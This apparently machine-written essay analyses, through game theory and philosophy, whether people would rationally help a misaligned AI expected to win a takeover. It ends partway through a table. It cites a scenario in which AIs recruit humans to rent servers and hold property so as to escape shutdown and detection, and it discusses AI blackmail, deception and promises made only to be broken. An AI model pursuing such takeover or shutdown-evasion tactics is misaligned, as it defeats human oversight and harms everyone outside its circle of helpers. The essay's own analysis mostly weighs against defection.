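# Siding with an AI that is expected to win: a collective action problem

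## The argument for joining the likely winner, and what it costs everyone

A misaligned AI is an artificial intelligence that pursues goals its makers did not intend. AI risk researchers worry that such a system, or many of them acting together, could one day try to take control of the world from humans, and could succeed. Humanity may not be a single side in that conflict, although much of the writing on this danger treats it as one. An AI short of hardware, money or legal standing would have uses for human helpers, and some people might decide that helping was in their interest.

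*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by the AI-risk analyst Holden Karnofsky on his blog Cold Takes, describes how AIs that wanted to be safe from shutdown could recruit people to rent servers and acquire property for them. Because a human would officially own the property, the authorities would have trouble detecting the danger. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could recruit some of these people by honestly telling them that the AIs will probably end up in charge and will then treat their helpers better.

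Anyone who receives such an offer can defect, by knowingly helping the AI against humanity in the hope of personal reward, or stay loyal, by refusing to help it. Staying loyal doesn't require fighting the AI. Each defector makes the AI's victory slightly more likely, so even if each person gains by defecting, together they can all end up worse off. Social scientists call this a collective action problem.

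### The argument, and who has come near to making it

The argument is strongest when it needs no sympathy for the AI at all. Take a woman who would much rather humanity won. She believes that the AI will probably win anyway. She is one person among billions, and nothing she does will noticeably change the odds. If the AI wins, its helpers may live well and everyone else may get nothing; a system in control of the world's resources could keep its helpers in comfort at almost no cost to itself. If humanity wins, she will face punishment, but a punishment has limits. She cannot choose the winner. She can choose only where she is standing when the matter is settled, and if the odds are bad enough she does better standing with the AI. Her wish for a human victory is sincere, and it has no bearing on what she should do. (The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, in which a person takes up belief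 in God for the sake of the possible payoff.)

Hardly anyone has publicly made this case for themselves. The engineer Anthony Levandowski came close when he founded Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI. Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* quotes the church's manifesto, which predicts a transition in "who is in charge of the planet" and suggests that machines may need to see "who is friendly to their cause and who is not". This combines the prudence just described with worship. The church had a small following. Religion Watch's *On/File* noted in December 2023 that it had closed, that Levandowski had revived it, and that it had reportedly drawn a couple of thousand people.

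A more explicit version came up in an online debate about whether an AI system would do better to side with humans or with the AIs that come after it. One participant put himself in the AI's place by imagining that an alien species with alien values was oppressing him and also building AI. He wrote that he would likely side with the AI systems because he would have a decent chance of getting something in return, whereas he would expect the aliens to let him down even if the individuals he dealt with meant well. His test of which side is better at repaying those who help it applies beyond this example. It would be unfair, though, to read the example as a plan to betray humanity, since his aliens were oppressors and he owed them nothing.

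Another participant in the debate objected that an AI seeking as much power as possible can make promises it doesn't intend to keep. It can keep small promises while human institutions can still constrain it, so its behaviour before victory is poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards. The argument then holds only in a weaker form, in which the promised reward counts for less because the AI may never deliver it.

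### Other reasons for helping an AI

People might also help an AI for reasons that have little to do with backing a winner. Some think that AI ought to succeed humanity. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by reward), who said that "we should not resist succession" and that consciousness can go on without "meat humans". This view does not depend on the AI's odds. Someone who holds it has the same reason to welcome an AI with a one per cent chance of winning as one with a ninety per cent chance, needs no promise of reward, and may ignore threats of punishment. Holding the view is not in itself defection, because a person who neither resists nor helps an AI has stayed loyal in the sense defined above.

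People might also help an AI out of affection. Someone who has come to see it as a friend or partner might do so with no opinion about its goals and no interest in a reward.

Coercion is harder to separate from self-interest. Cold Takes lists blackmail, threats, manipulation and deception alongside honest promises. A threat to punish holdouts after an AI victory creates the same incentive as a promise to reward helpers, since either way helpers end up better off than people who refused. Blackmail that takes effect immediately is different because the victim's incentive to comply doesn't depend on who wins. A person who helps because an AI has deceived them about what they are doing is not defecting.

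People can also lose control to AI without anyone changing sides. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, states come to depend more on taxing AI profits than on their citizens' labour, and human influence declines without any coordinated bid for power. This is also a collective action problem, and arguably a likelier one. But nobody in it is trying to predict which side will win, so a remedy aimed at would-be defectors, such as a penalty for helping the enemy, would not address it.

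The distinctions matter because most of the remedies for defection work on people who weigh what they stand to gain or lose. A better chance of human victory, a heavier sanction or a less believable promise from the AI should all sway someone who only wants to be on the winning side, but they may not sway someone who believes in the AI's cause.

### Olson and Tullock

The modern theory of collective action problems begins with the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if all of them are rational and agree on the goal and on how to reach it. Many social scientists had assumed that they would. In a large group, one person's contribution makes no perceptible difference, and each person enjoys the result whether or not they contributed. So rational, self-interested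 people will hold back unless somebody coerces them or offers them a separate incentive that depends on their own conduct. Olson exempted small groups, where some voluntary effort may well occur, though usually less than would be best for the members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* uses air pollution as an example. If one person pollutes less, the difference is too small for anyone to notice, including that person, so governments pass laws to make people pollute less.

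Olson's free rider only fails to help, but in some conflicts people can also join the other side. The economist Gordon Tullock considered such a case in *The paradox of revolution* (1971), which compares what an individual can expect from joining a revolt, helping the government put it down, and staying at home. Courtois, Nessah and Tazdaït (2024) give a simplified version in *Revolutions and rational choice*. Suppose a successful revolt is worth V to a citizen, and taking part has an expected cost of C. The rebels may be strong enough to win without the citizen, or too weak to win even with the citizen's help, and in both situations taking part only adds the cost. Taking part changes the outcome only if the two sides are so evenly matched that one more person decides it. If p₂ is the probability of that even match, the net gain from taking part is p₂V − C. In a country of millions p₂ is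 tiny, so p₂V is close to zero even if V is large.

That leaves what each side can do to the individual personally. Tullock wrote that "the discounted value of the rewards and punishment is the crucial factor", a claim that Tännsjö (2007) quotes and disputes in *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*. The rewards might include a post in the new government. Econlib's biography of Tullock reports his observation that most successful revolutionaries had been high officials of the government they overthrew. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, adds a point about timing that matters a good deal for AI: the old government can punish rebels only if it survives, and the rebels can hand out posts only if they replace it. The individual therefore has to discount each side's promises and threats by its chance of winning.

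Tullock's theory predicts revolutions poorly. It implies that mass participation should almost never occur, but Courtois and colleagues point out that vast numbers of people have taken part in revolutions. The theory is better at explaining what sways individuals who are deciding whether to join. They recount Samuel Popkin's study of Vietnam under French rule, where religious and communist organisations won over peasants with benefits reserved for members, such as help in court against a landlord or a lower rent. Critics reply that somebody must first have built the organisation that provides these rewards, at great risk and for no pay, and that the theory doesn't explain why anyone would. This objection is strong against theories of human rebellion but much weaker in the case of an AI, which could pay its first human recruit out of its own resources and would not need a human movement to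 exist beforehand.

Tännsjö similarly notes that ordinary free riding on a revolution does little harm to the other rebels, but a ruler who knows the theory can pay people to stay away and punish those who join. This creates a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, though all would prefer joint loyalty to joint defection. An AI that offers rewards to defectors would do the same.

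### The payoff from changing sides

Tullock's reasoning needs only slight changes to fit the case of an AI. Let p be the probability that the AI wins, and δ (delta) the amount by which one person's defection raises it. A loyal person's life is worth H to that person if humanity wins and A if the AI wins. The AI promises a reward R and delivers it with probability k, so the expected reward after an AI victory is kR. A defector suffers a sanction S if humanity wins. The expected payoffs are then:

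- for staying loyal: (1 − p)·H + p·A
- for defecting: (1 − p − δ)·(H − S) + (p + δ)·(A + kR)

Subtract the payoff for loyalty from the payoff for defection, and it turns out that defection pays if

p·kR − (1 − p)·S − δ(H − S − A − kR) > 0.

The first term is the reward weighted by the AI's chance of winning, and the second is the sanction weighted by humanity's. The last term captures the harm that defectors do to themselves by making the AI's victory likelier. For one person among a great many, δ is close to zero and so is that term. What is left is a simple threshold: defection pays whenever p is above

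p* = S / (S + kR).

H and A have dropped out, so how much a person stands to lose from an AI victory plays no part in the decision, just as V played almost no part in Tullock's analysis.

An example shows how this affects a group. Its numbers are made up, and nobody has estimated the real ones. Let H = 100, A = 0, R = 50, k = 0.5 and S = 40. Then kR = 25, and p* = 40/65, or about 0.615. Suppose a million people could defect, and all of them together would raise p by 0.35 in equal shares, so one person's δ is 0.00000035. If the AI starts with a 65 per cent chance of winning, a single defector gains 0.65 × 25 − 0.35 × 40 = 2.25, minus about 0.00001 for the last term of the formula. H would have to rise from 100 to more than six million before the harm defectors do to themselves was enough to stop them.

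The others have the same reason to defect, and the sums change as they do:

| Share who defect | Chance that the AI wins | Payoff to a loyal person | Payoff to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 35 | 37.25 (for the first to defect) |
| A quarter | 0.74 | 26.25 | 34.19 |
| Half | 0.83 | 17.5 | 31.13 |
| All | 1 | 0 (for a lone holdout) | 25 |

At every stage a defector does better than a loyal person, and the advantage grows from 2.25 to 25. But the defector's payoff falls as more people defect. Once roughly 18 per cent of the group have defected, even the defectors are worse off than if nobody had. When everyone has defected, the AI is certain to win and each of the million members gets 25, instead of the 35 they would have had if all had stayed loyal. People outside the group, to whom the AI offered nothing, drop from 35 to zero if their stakes are the same. If the AI's odds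 of winning were lower at the start, the game would have a different structure and people might stay loyal.

The example also shows how much the choice to defect depends on believing the AI. If k is 0.25 instead of 0.5, p* rises to about 0.76, and at the same 65 per cent odds the first defector would lose almost 6 by changing sides.

The argument also depends on selfishness, and on this point Tännsjö's reasoning is stronger than Tullock's. Tullock held that the public good carries very little weight in the decision, even for people who care about it. Tännsjö answers that a person who cares about everybody must multiply the tiny chance of making a difference by the number of people affected. In the example, one defection causes each of the other 999,999 people an expected loss of 0.000035, which is too small for anyone to feel. These losses total 35, more than fifteen times what the defector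 gains. A person who gave the others even a tenth of the weight she gave herself would stay loyal.

Algebra can't settle whether real people would behave like the woman in the argument. Game theorists can work out when defecting benefits a player, how a few well-placed offers might split a group, and what a penalty or conditional pledge would change, but their results hold for the calculating players they assume. Experiments with volunteers can isolate the effect of a bribe or a larger group, though only for stakes that are trivial compared with these. Studies of protests and pledge campaigns follow people making real decisions, whose causes are harder to separate. Strikes and revolutionary oaths come closest to the stakes in question, since employers and governments really did pay some people to break ranks and punish others for refusing. But they still needed workers and subjects afterward,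 which gave them a reason to keep their promises. An AI that had won might need nobody, and there is no precedent for judging whether it would keep its promises.

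## Theory: the argument as a wager

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that believing in God is the better bet for someone who cannot tell whether God exists. A person who sides with an AI because it will probably win reasons in much the same way, so philosophers' objections to Pascal are worth testing against that person's reasoning too.

### The two tables

*Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the wager as a decision table. Each row is something a person can do, each column is a way the world might be, and each cell is what the person gets from that action in that world. The symbols f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for finite values.

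| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The expected value of a row is the sum of its cells, each multiplied by the probability of its column. If God exists with probability g, wagering for God is worth g × ∞ + (1 − g) × f₁. This is infinite for any g above zero, while wagering against God has a finite value. So anyone who gives God's existence a probability above zero should wager for God.

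The argument for defection fits the same form. With the numbers of the running example, in which the AI keeps its promise half the time, the table is:

| | The AI wins | Humanity wins |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | A + kR = 25 | H − S = 60 |
| Stay loyal | A = 0 | H = 100 |

The stakes here are finite, so the defector can't claim, as Pascal did, that any positive probability is enough. She gains only if p is above the threshold p*, which is about 0.615 with these numbers. But she needs that claim less than Pascal did, because she thinks an AI victory is likely and not just possible. The biggest difference between the two bets is that defecting changes the probability of an AI victory, while Pascal could rightly assume that believing in God has no effect on whether God exists.

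Because her stakes are finite, the defector also avoids a flaw in Pascal's argument. Antony Duff and Hájek pointed out that a person could toss a coin and wager for God only if it landed heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as wagering outright. Going out for a hamburger has that expected value too, if there is some small chance of becoming a believer afterwards. Pascal's premises therefore don't single out wagering for God as the best choice. For the defector at p = 0.65, tossing a coin between loyalty (35) and defection (37.25) is worth about 36.1, which is less than defecting outright.

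### "If it wins anyway"

The phrase "if it wins anyway" implies a second argument, which seems to need no probabilities. Suppose the woman is sure that nobody will find out what she did, so S is zero. If humanity wins, she gets 100 whichever side she took. If the AI wins, she gets 25 if she defected and nothing if she stayed loyal. Defecting is never worse than staying loyal and is sometimes better, so decision theorists would say that it dominates. She might conclude that she can defect without estimating p.

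Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, explain that this kind of reasoning is safe only if the person's choice doesn't change the probability of any column. Charlow, in *Modus Ponens and the Logic of Decision*, gives the example of a man who enjoys smoking. If he is going to get cancer, he would rather have smoked, and the same is true if he isn't, so the argument goes that he should smoke. Each premise sounds right alone, but the conclusion is absurd because smoking makes him more likely to get cancer.

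A defector with real influence makes the smoker's mistake. Suppose an engineer's help would raise the AI's chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.95, and he again risks no sanction. Loyalty is worth 0.35 × 100 = 35 to him, and defection is worth 0.95 × 25 + 0.05 × 100 = 28.75. He does worse by defecting, even though defection looked at least as good as loyalty whether the AI won or lost.

Pascal's own dominance argument is stronger than this. In the simplest version of his wager, betting on God brings either everything or the status quo, and betting against God brings either misery or the status quo. The worst result of the first bet is as good as the best result of the second, so no change in the probabilities could make betting against God the better choice. Defection has no such guarantee, because its worst result (25) is far below the best result of loyalty (100).

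One person among a great many barely shifts the odds, so for that person the dominance argument is very nearly right. It is bad advice for the whole group, because in the running example the AI is certain to win if everyone follows it. The AI may well win whatever any one person does, but the group's combined choices could still change the outcome.

Ancient philosophers knew a closely related argument, which Cicero reports in *de Fato* (*On Fate*). If you are ill, you are fated either to recover or not to recover. Whichever is fated will happen whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. This is called the "idle argument" in the Logic Museum's translation, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero adds that the argument doesn't depend on fate, since it works just as well if the statement "you will recover" has been true from all eternity.

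The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, who believed in fate, replied that some events are fated only together with others. Laius can't be fated to have a son, Oedipus, without sleeping with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia without an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "confatal" and thought that calling the doctor and recovering could be confatal too.

An AI's victory may be confatal with the help it receives. An AI that lacks hardware, money and legal standing might win only because people supply them, just as Milo can wrestle only if he has an opponent. A forecast that the AI will win may therefore include a guess about how many people will defect. In the running example, the AI has a 65 per cent chance if nobody defects. A forecaster who put its chance at 90 per cent could be describing the same AI and guessing that about seven in ten of the group will defect to it.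 Someone who defects because of that forecast is treating other people's defection as a fixed fact about the AI.

Chrysippus's reply that calling the doctor may itself be fated gives no guidance to a patient who is still deciding whether to call. The sceptic Carneades rejected the reply and attacked fate directly. He argued that if earlier causes settle everything, nothing is in our power, but something plainly is. A defector doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because her argument relies only on probabilities.

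In *Bringing About the Past* (1964), the philosopher Michael Dummett finds a different fault in the argument. He recalls that a version of it was popular in London during the wartime bombing. In this version, either a bomb will kill you or it won't. If it will, precautions are useless, and if it won't, they are unnecessary, so there is no reason to go to the shelter. Dummett lets the fatalist move from "you will not be killed" to "if you take no precautions, you will not be killed", but only in a very weak sense of "if", in which the sentence is true merely because its second half is true. In the same sense, "if you take no precautions, you will be killed" can also be true. Both sentences are true of someone who survives because they went to the shelter, so the first can't show that the shelter was unnecessary.

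"The AI will win even if people stay loyal" can be read in the same two ways. It may only repeat a prediction that the AI will win, or it may mean that the AI would still win if everyone refused to help it. The second claim is much stronger and needs its own evidence, such as an account of how the AI would win without human help.

### Rival AIs and distrustful victors

The best-known objection to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. Denis Diderot remarked that "an Imam could reason just as well this way", and J. L. Mackie added Anabaptists, Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin. If each god offers an infinite reward, the expected values are all equal. George Schlesinger proposed breaking the tie by betting on the most probable god, but Pascal's argument doesn't contain that rule.

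Several AIs could also compete for control. Because the stakes are finite, their offers don't tie, and the force of the objection can be calculated. Suppose that the 65 per cent chance of an AI victory is split evenly between two rivals, each of which rewards only its own helpers. A person who helps one of them is rewarded with probability 0.325 and still faces the human sanction with probability 0.35. Her net gain is 0.325 × 25 − 0.35 × 40, or about −5.9, so she does better to stay loyal. If the other AI would also punish her as severely as humans would, her net gain falls to about −18.9. Good evidence about which AI is ahead would shrink this loss, and people can at least observe how AIs are doing, whereas Pascal held that reason could decide nothing about God.

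A victor might also dislike the people who defected to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes those who bet on him and rewards those who don't. William James suggested, more mildly, that God might withhold the reward from people who believe for mercenary reasons. An AI could reason that someone who betrayed her own side for a reward might do it again.

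If the result is only that she may go unpaid, it lowers k, the chance that the AI delivers. The effect on the running example, with R = 50 and S = 40, is large:

| k | Expected reward kR | Threshold p* | Gain from defecting at p = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.615 | 2.25 |
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.762 | −5.88 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.889 | −10.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.988 | −13.68 |

At k = 0.1, the AI must be almost 89 per cent likely to win before defection is worthwhile. It would have to promise a reward of 250, five times as much, to bring the threshold back to 61.5 per cent.

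As long as k is above zero, p* stays below 1, so a person who is sure enough of the AI's victory still gains by defecting. Active punishment of defectors can remove that gain. At k = 0.1, a 30 per cent chance of a punishment of 100 turns the expected reward of 5 into an expected loss of 25, so nobody gains by defecting, whatever the value of p. It is hard to say how likely such punishment is. A victor that still had enemies would have much more reason to fear people who change sides than one with complete control.

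### Inflated rewards

An AI that people don't trust could promise a larger reward. For any p and k above zero, some finite R gives defection a higher expected value than loyalty. If the AI has a 1 per cent chance of winning and a 0.1 per cent chance of keeping its word, R must exceed about 3.96 million, nearly 40,000 times the example's value for a loyal person's life after a human victory.

This is the structure of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. Hájek and Jackson's *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* retells the version that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion. He therefore expects to receive 100 happy days on average in exchange for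 one, so he hands over the wallet.

Most people feel that he has gone wrong, but philosophers disagree about where. Some would treat very small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson report that this policy is hard to state without paradox and that, in Petra Kosonen's view, it exposes a person to a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Others imagine a second mugger who would pay the victim just as much to keep his wallet, so that the two promises cancel. The alternative is to accept fanaticism, the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is worth more than a modest certain good if the prize, though finite, is good enough. Hájek and Jackson leave the matter open.

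A person weighing an AI's offer may not have to decide how to treat tiny chances of enormous rewards. If a promise becomes less believable at least as fast as it grows, kR stops rising, and there may be a limit to how much reward a person can enjoy. Pascal's mugging is a fair comparison when someone urges defection on a 1 per cent chance of an AI victory, but it doesn't answer the original argument. If the AI has a 0.65 chance of winning (p) and a 0.5 chance of keeping its promise (k), the defector collects her reward with probability 0.325, which is not negligible.

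Inflating the stakes can also favor loyalty, if H is large enough. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, faces a similar problem when he asks whether to build advanced AI at all. He counts the destruction of humanity by AI as an infinite loss. But humanity might also die out without an AI that could have saved it, so he treats the two infinite losses as cancelling and decides by the ordinary benefits of AI. This step is doubtful because infinity minus infinity is undefined, as Hájek notes in the encyclopedia entry, so the ordinary benefits can't settle the question either. The defector's table likewise gives no answer if it has infinities on both sides.

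Uncertainty about the odds damages the finite wager more than Pascal's. Hájek and Jackson discuss people whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Pascal's argument supports the same choice across the whole range, provided the range excludes zero. The defector needs the whole range to lie above p*. If she knows only that the AI's chance of winning is between 40 and 90 per cent, then in the example with k = 0.5 she loses 14 by defecting if the chance is 40 per cent and gains 18.5 if it is 90 per cent. Nobody has a reliable way to measure p for a conflict that has never happened, so this may be the most practical of the objections.

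### The morality of the bet

The defector can rent a server for an AI without believing anything in particular. The argument therefore avoids a familiar objection to Pascal's wager, which is that people can't believe something just because believing it would benefit them.

The moral complaints are more serious. Voltaire thought it indecent to talk of winnings and losses on such a grave subject. Terence Penelhum argued that if God denies eternal happiness to honest unbelievers, anyone who bets on God becomes complicit in an immoral plan. Philip Quinn answered that God does no wrong by favouring believers, as long as he treats everyone else justly.

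The complicity objection is stronger against the defector than against the believer, because defecting helps the AI win, while believing doesn't make God's plan any likelier to succeed. Quinn's answer also fails for the defector if the AI's victory leaves loyal people with nothing. The objection is just as strong when the stakes are finite, because it doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

This argument shows that defection is wrong, but not that it is imprudent. A person who cares only about herself could accept it fully and still defect. It can persuade people who give some weight to others, but on Tännsjö's reasoning, the calculation gives a different result for them anyway.

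### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on Less Wrong, a community blog about rationality and AI, that replaces the reward with a threat. An article on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI-safety research, describes it in detail. Roko imagined a powerful and supposedly benevolent future AI that wanted to have come into existence as early as possible. It might have committed itself to punishing anyone who had known about the dangers facing humanity and had not given all their spare income to averting them. People who foresaw the punishment would then donate. In the version that spread, the AI tortures everyone who imagined it and didn't help to create it. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing it was supposed to put a person at risk. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's*, a paper on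 implicit religion, considers what the idea takes from older religious arguments.

The popular version can be summarized in a table like this, where c is what a person gives up by helping and T is the harm done by the torture. The table leaves out any other effects of the AI, which are the same in both rows.

| | The AI exists and punishes | The AI exists but does not punish | The AI never exists |
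|---|---|---|---|
| Help to create it | −c | −c | −c |
| Refuse | −T | 0 | 0 |

If the first column has probability q, helping is the better choice when qT is greater than c. If the punishment T is severe enough, this holds for almost any q, so the basilisk works like Pascal's mugging with a punishment in place of the prize.

Most readers rejected the argument because they saw no reason to expect the first column. Once the AI exists, torturing people uses up resources and can't change what they did. Roko had tried to get around this with timeless decision theory, a proposal by Less Wrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. It recommends cooperating with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma, because both copies will make the same choice. Roko argued that a future AI would be similarly linked to a person who could predict it accurately, so its policy could influence her before it existed.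 But such a link requires very detailed knowledge of the AI, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth has it. He added that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never used resources to carry it out.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which led outsiders to conclude that Less Wrong's users believed in the basilisk. According to the Alignment Forum article, they mostly didn't. The two sites are closely connected, so the article is not a neutral source, but it points out that critics have offered no evidence apart from the ban. Roko himself thought his argument was a reason never to build an AI of this kind.

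Another, simpler reply is that the AI can't punish anyone unless people create it. If everybody refuses, the outcome in the last column is certain and nobody is punished for refusing, so the threat matters only to someone who expects others to give in. This reply only partly applies to an AI that already exists. In the running example, universal refusal lowers the AI's chance of winning from 1 to 0.65, so a loyal person still has a good deal to fear.

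A threat against loyal people gives the same incentive to defect as a reward does, but a policy of refusal works better against threats than against rewards. Carrying out a threat leaves the AI worse off, so it gains nothing by threatening someone it knows will never give in, and that person ends up no worse off than if the AI had left her alone. An AI that can't tell who will give in may still threaten everyone. A person who refuses every offer, by contrast, goes without the rewards. Yudkowsky accordingly held that a well-designed agent would ignore blackmail but accept trades that benefit both sides. An AI's offer to a defector benefits both of them and harms everyone else, so a policy of defying threats doesn't make the offer less tempting.

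The doubt about follow-through does apply to offers. Once the AI has won, neither payment nor torture can change whether people helped it, which is a reason to set k low.

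## Theory: whether one person's defection makes a difference

A defector accused of betraying other people can reply that her help to the AI changed nothing. She may mean that one person's help is too small to matter, or that somebody else would have given it if she had refused. In the running example, the first person to defect gains about 2.25, and the other members of the group lose about 35 in total. Her excuse works only if something is wrong with the figure of 35.

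### Harms too small to notice

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, Glover (1975) imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village at lunchtime. Each of the hundred villagers has a plate of a hundred baked beans, and each bandit eats one plateful. A week later the bandits come back, and this time each takes one bean from every plate. The villagers are as hungry as they were the week before, but because nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Bean Counting*, 2013).

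*Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course at Pomona College, explains Glover's answer, which is to count each bandit's harm as a fraction of the total rather than as zero. So each bandit has taken a hundred beans, or one whole lunch. Similarly, the defector takes 0.000035 from each of 999,999 people, which adds up to about a third of what a human victory is worth to one of them.

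Dividing a total among the people who contributed to it can mislead. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) lists this first among five mistakes in "moral mathematics". Suppose that four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth person can either join them or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. If the fifth person joins, the ten die and no more miners are saved, yet dividing the hundred lives by five credits that person with saving twenty. Parfit instead compares what happens if a person acts with what happens if that person doesn't. The figure of 35 rests on the same comparison, because it is calculated from δ, the change that one defection makes to the AI's chances.

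Defection also differs from stealing beans in that the AI either wins or doesn't, so nobody loses 0.000035. One defection has about one chance in 2.9 million of turning a human victory into an AI victory, and if it does, the others lose nearly 100 million in total. Parfit counts ignoring such a small chance as another mistake. A nuclear engineer shouldn't ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Parfit makes the same point about voting. If one vote has a chance of one in a hundred million of deciding a US presidential election, and there are two hundred million Americans, then voting does more good than harm as long as the better candidate would benefit the average American by more than half of what the voter loses by voting.

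The size of the group makes little difference to this reasoning. In a group of two million with the same combined influence, each person's δ would be half as large, but each defection would harm twice as many people. Counting people outside the group makes a much larger difference. If eight billion of them have the same stakes, their combined expected loss from a single defection is 280,000. For her gain of 2.25 to outweigh that loss, a defector would have to care about herself more than 120,000 times as much as she cares about each of them.

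Without the outsiders, the moral case against defecting would weaken as more people defected. If the AI wins instead of humanity, each person who has defected loses only 35, while each loyal person loses 100. The gain from defecting also grows as the AI's odds improve. Once about 72 per cent of the group have defected, the next person to defect gains more than the other members lose.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, extends Parfit's reasoning about small chances to collective harms in general. His main example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens farmers raise, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more. On average, then, buying one chicken causes one chicken to suffer.

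Kagan adds that a buyer's place in the queue is irrelevant. If exactly 25 people buy chickens, any of them could have prevented the order by staying away, and if 67 people do, none of them could have prevented either of the two orders. An AI might likewise win with more helpers than it needed, and each defector could then truthfully say afterwards that the AI would have won without their help. Parfit's answer is that if two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, both acted wrongly because together they killed him, even though neither shot made a difference.

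Kagan's argument depends on there being a threshold, and the philosopher Julia Nefsky doubts that there always is one. She uses Parfit's case in which ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man an extra drop at most, which seems too little to change how thirsty anyone feels. She concludes that some acts have no chance of making a difference (Nefsky 2016, *Featured Philosop-her*).

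Kagan replies to cases like this by imagining a torture machine with a thousand switches. The victim says he is not in pain when every switch is off and says he is when every switch is on, so at some point a single switch must change his answer. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, reports Nefsky's response that this is only the ancient paradox of the heap, which needs to be solved and doesn't prove the point. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks that Kagan's argument has serious gaps but that its conclusion is right, because the best theories of vagueness all imply a threshold. The dispute matters less for a conflict with an AI than for thirst, because whether somebody shuts down a data centre in time is not vague, even if the word "victory" is.

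Nefsky doesn't want to excuse anyone. She thinks an act can help bring about a result without making the difference to it. People commonly suppose this about their votes. On this view, a defector could be helping the AI even if it would have won without her. Asker (2023) argues in *The problem of collective impact* that this account fails by Nefsky's own standards.

Nefsky's criticism of other replies may be more useful here. One could tell the defector that, whatever her effect, she has joined a group that is harming humanity. Nefsky objects in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* that this reply assumes what the defector denies. If her help is useless, it is unclear why giving it makes her part of the group that does the harm. Someone who calls her an accomplice therefore still has to show that her help might matter.

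### Pivotal voters and the size of δ

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts that there are thresholds but denies that a person's chance of reaching one is as high as Kagan assumes. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. On Kagan's reasoning, each sale should cause the man to print about one extra shirt on average. But a customer who knows the sales history can be nearly certain that sales will not total exactly 18,001, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. The expected effect depends mostly on the distance between the usual number of buyers and the threshold. Kagan concedes the point for a shopper who knows exactly how many chickens other people will buy.

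A defector could say that the AI is as far from any threshold as the T-shirt seller. Elections are a useful comparison for judging that claim, because researchers have studied in some detail the chance that one voter is pivotal. In *Casting the Decisive Vote*, Ord (2023) derives a lower limit for that chance in a two-candidate election with n voters. The derivation assumes only that the curve showing the probability of each possible vote share has a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of the centre, so on at least one side the curve never falls as it approaches a tie. The total probability on that side is at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie is least likely if this probability is spread evenly over the n/2 results on that side, so the chance of a tie is at least u ÷ (n/2), or 2u/n.

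The limit is 1/n with even odds, 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10 per cent chance, and 1/(50n) if it has a 1 per cent chance. Estimates for real elections are of roughly this size. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) puts the chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election at about 1 in 10 million for voters in four close states and 1 in 60 million on average.

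Some models give far smaller numbers. Ord discusses one by the philosopher Jason Brennan that puts the chance at about 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659. It treats every voter as flipping the same coin, which has a 50.5 per cent chance of landing on one side. In a large electorate, the vote share would then almost certainly be very close to 50.5 per cent, so a tie is practically impossible. Ord objects that nobody knows the vote share that precisely before an election. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had nearly 2.5 million voters, depended on one tied seat. One more vote there for either party would have decided the whole election. The chance of a tie can still be tiny when one party is far ahead. Gelman (2024) says in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* that a tied presidential vote in California is much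 less likely than 1 in 20 million, although up to 20 million people vote there.

Suppose a conflict with an AI worked like an election among the group's million members, and the AI won if more than half defected. Ord's limit then gives the smallest δ consistent with each value of p. In a tie, half the other members are loyal and would lose 100 each, and half have defected and would lose 35 each, for an average loss of 67.5.

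| Chance that the AI wins (p) | Smallest δ | Gain to the defector | Smallest expected loss to other members | Smallest expected loss to eight billion outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 1 million | −7.5 | 67.5 | 800,000 |
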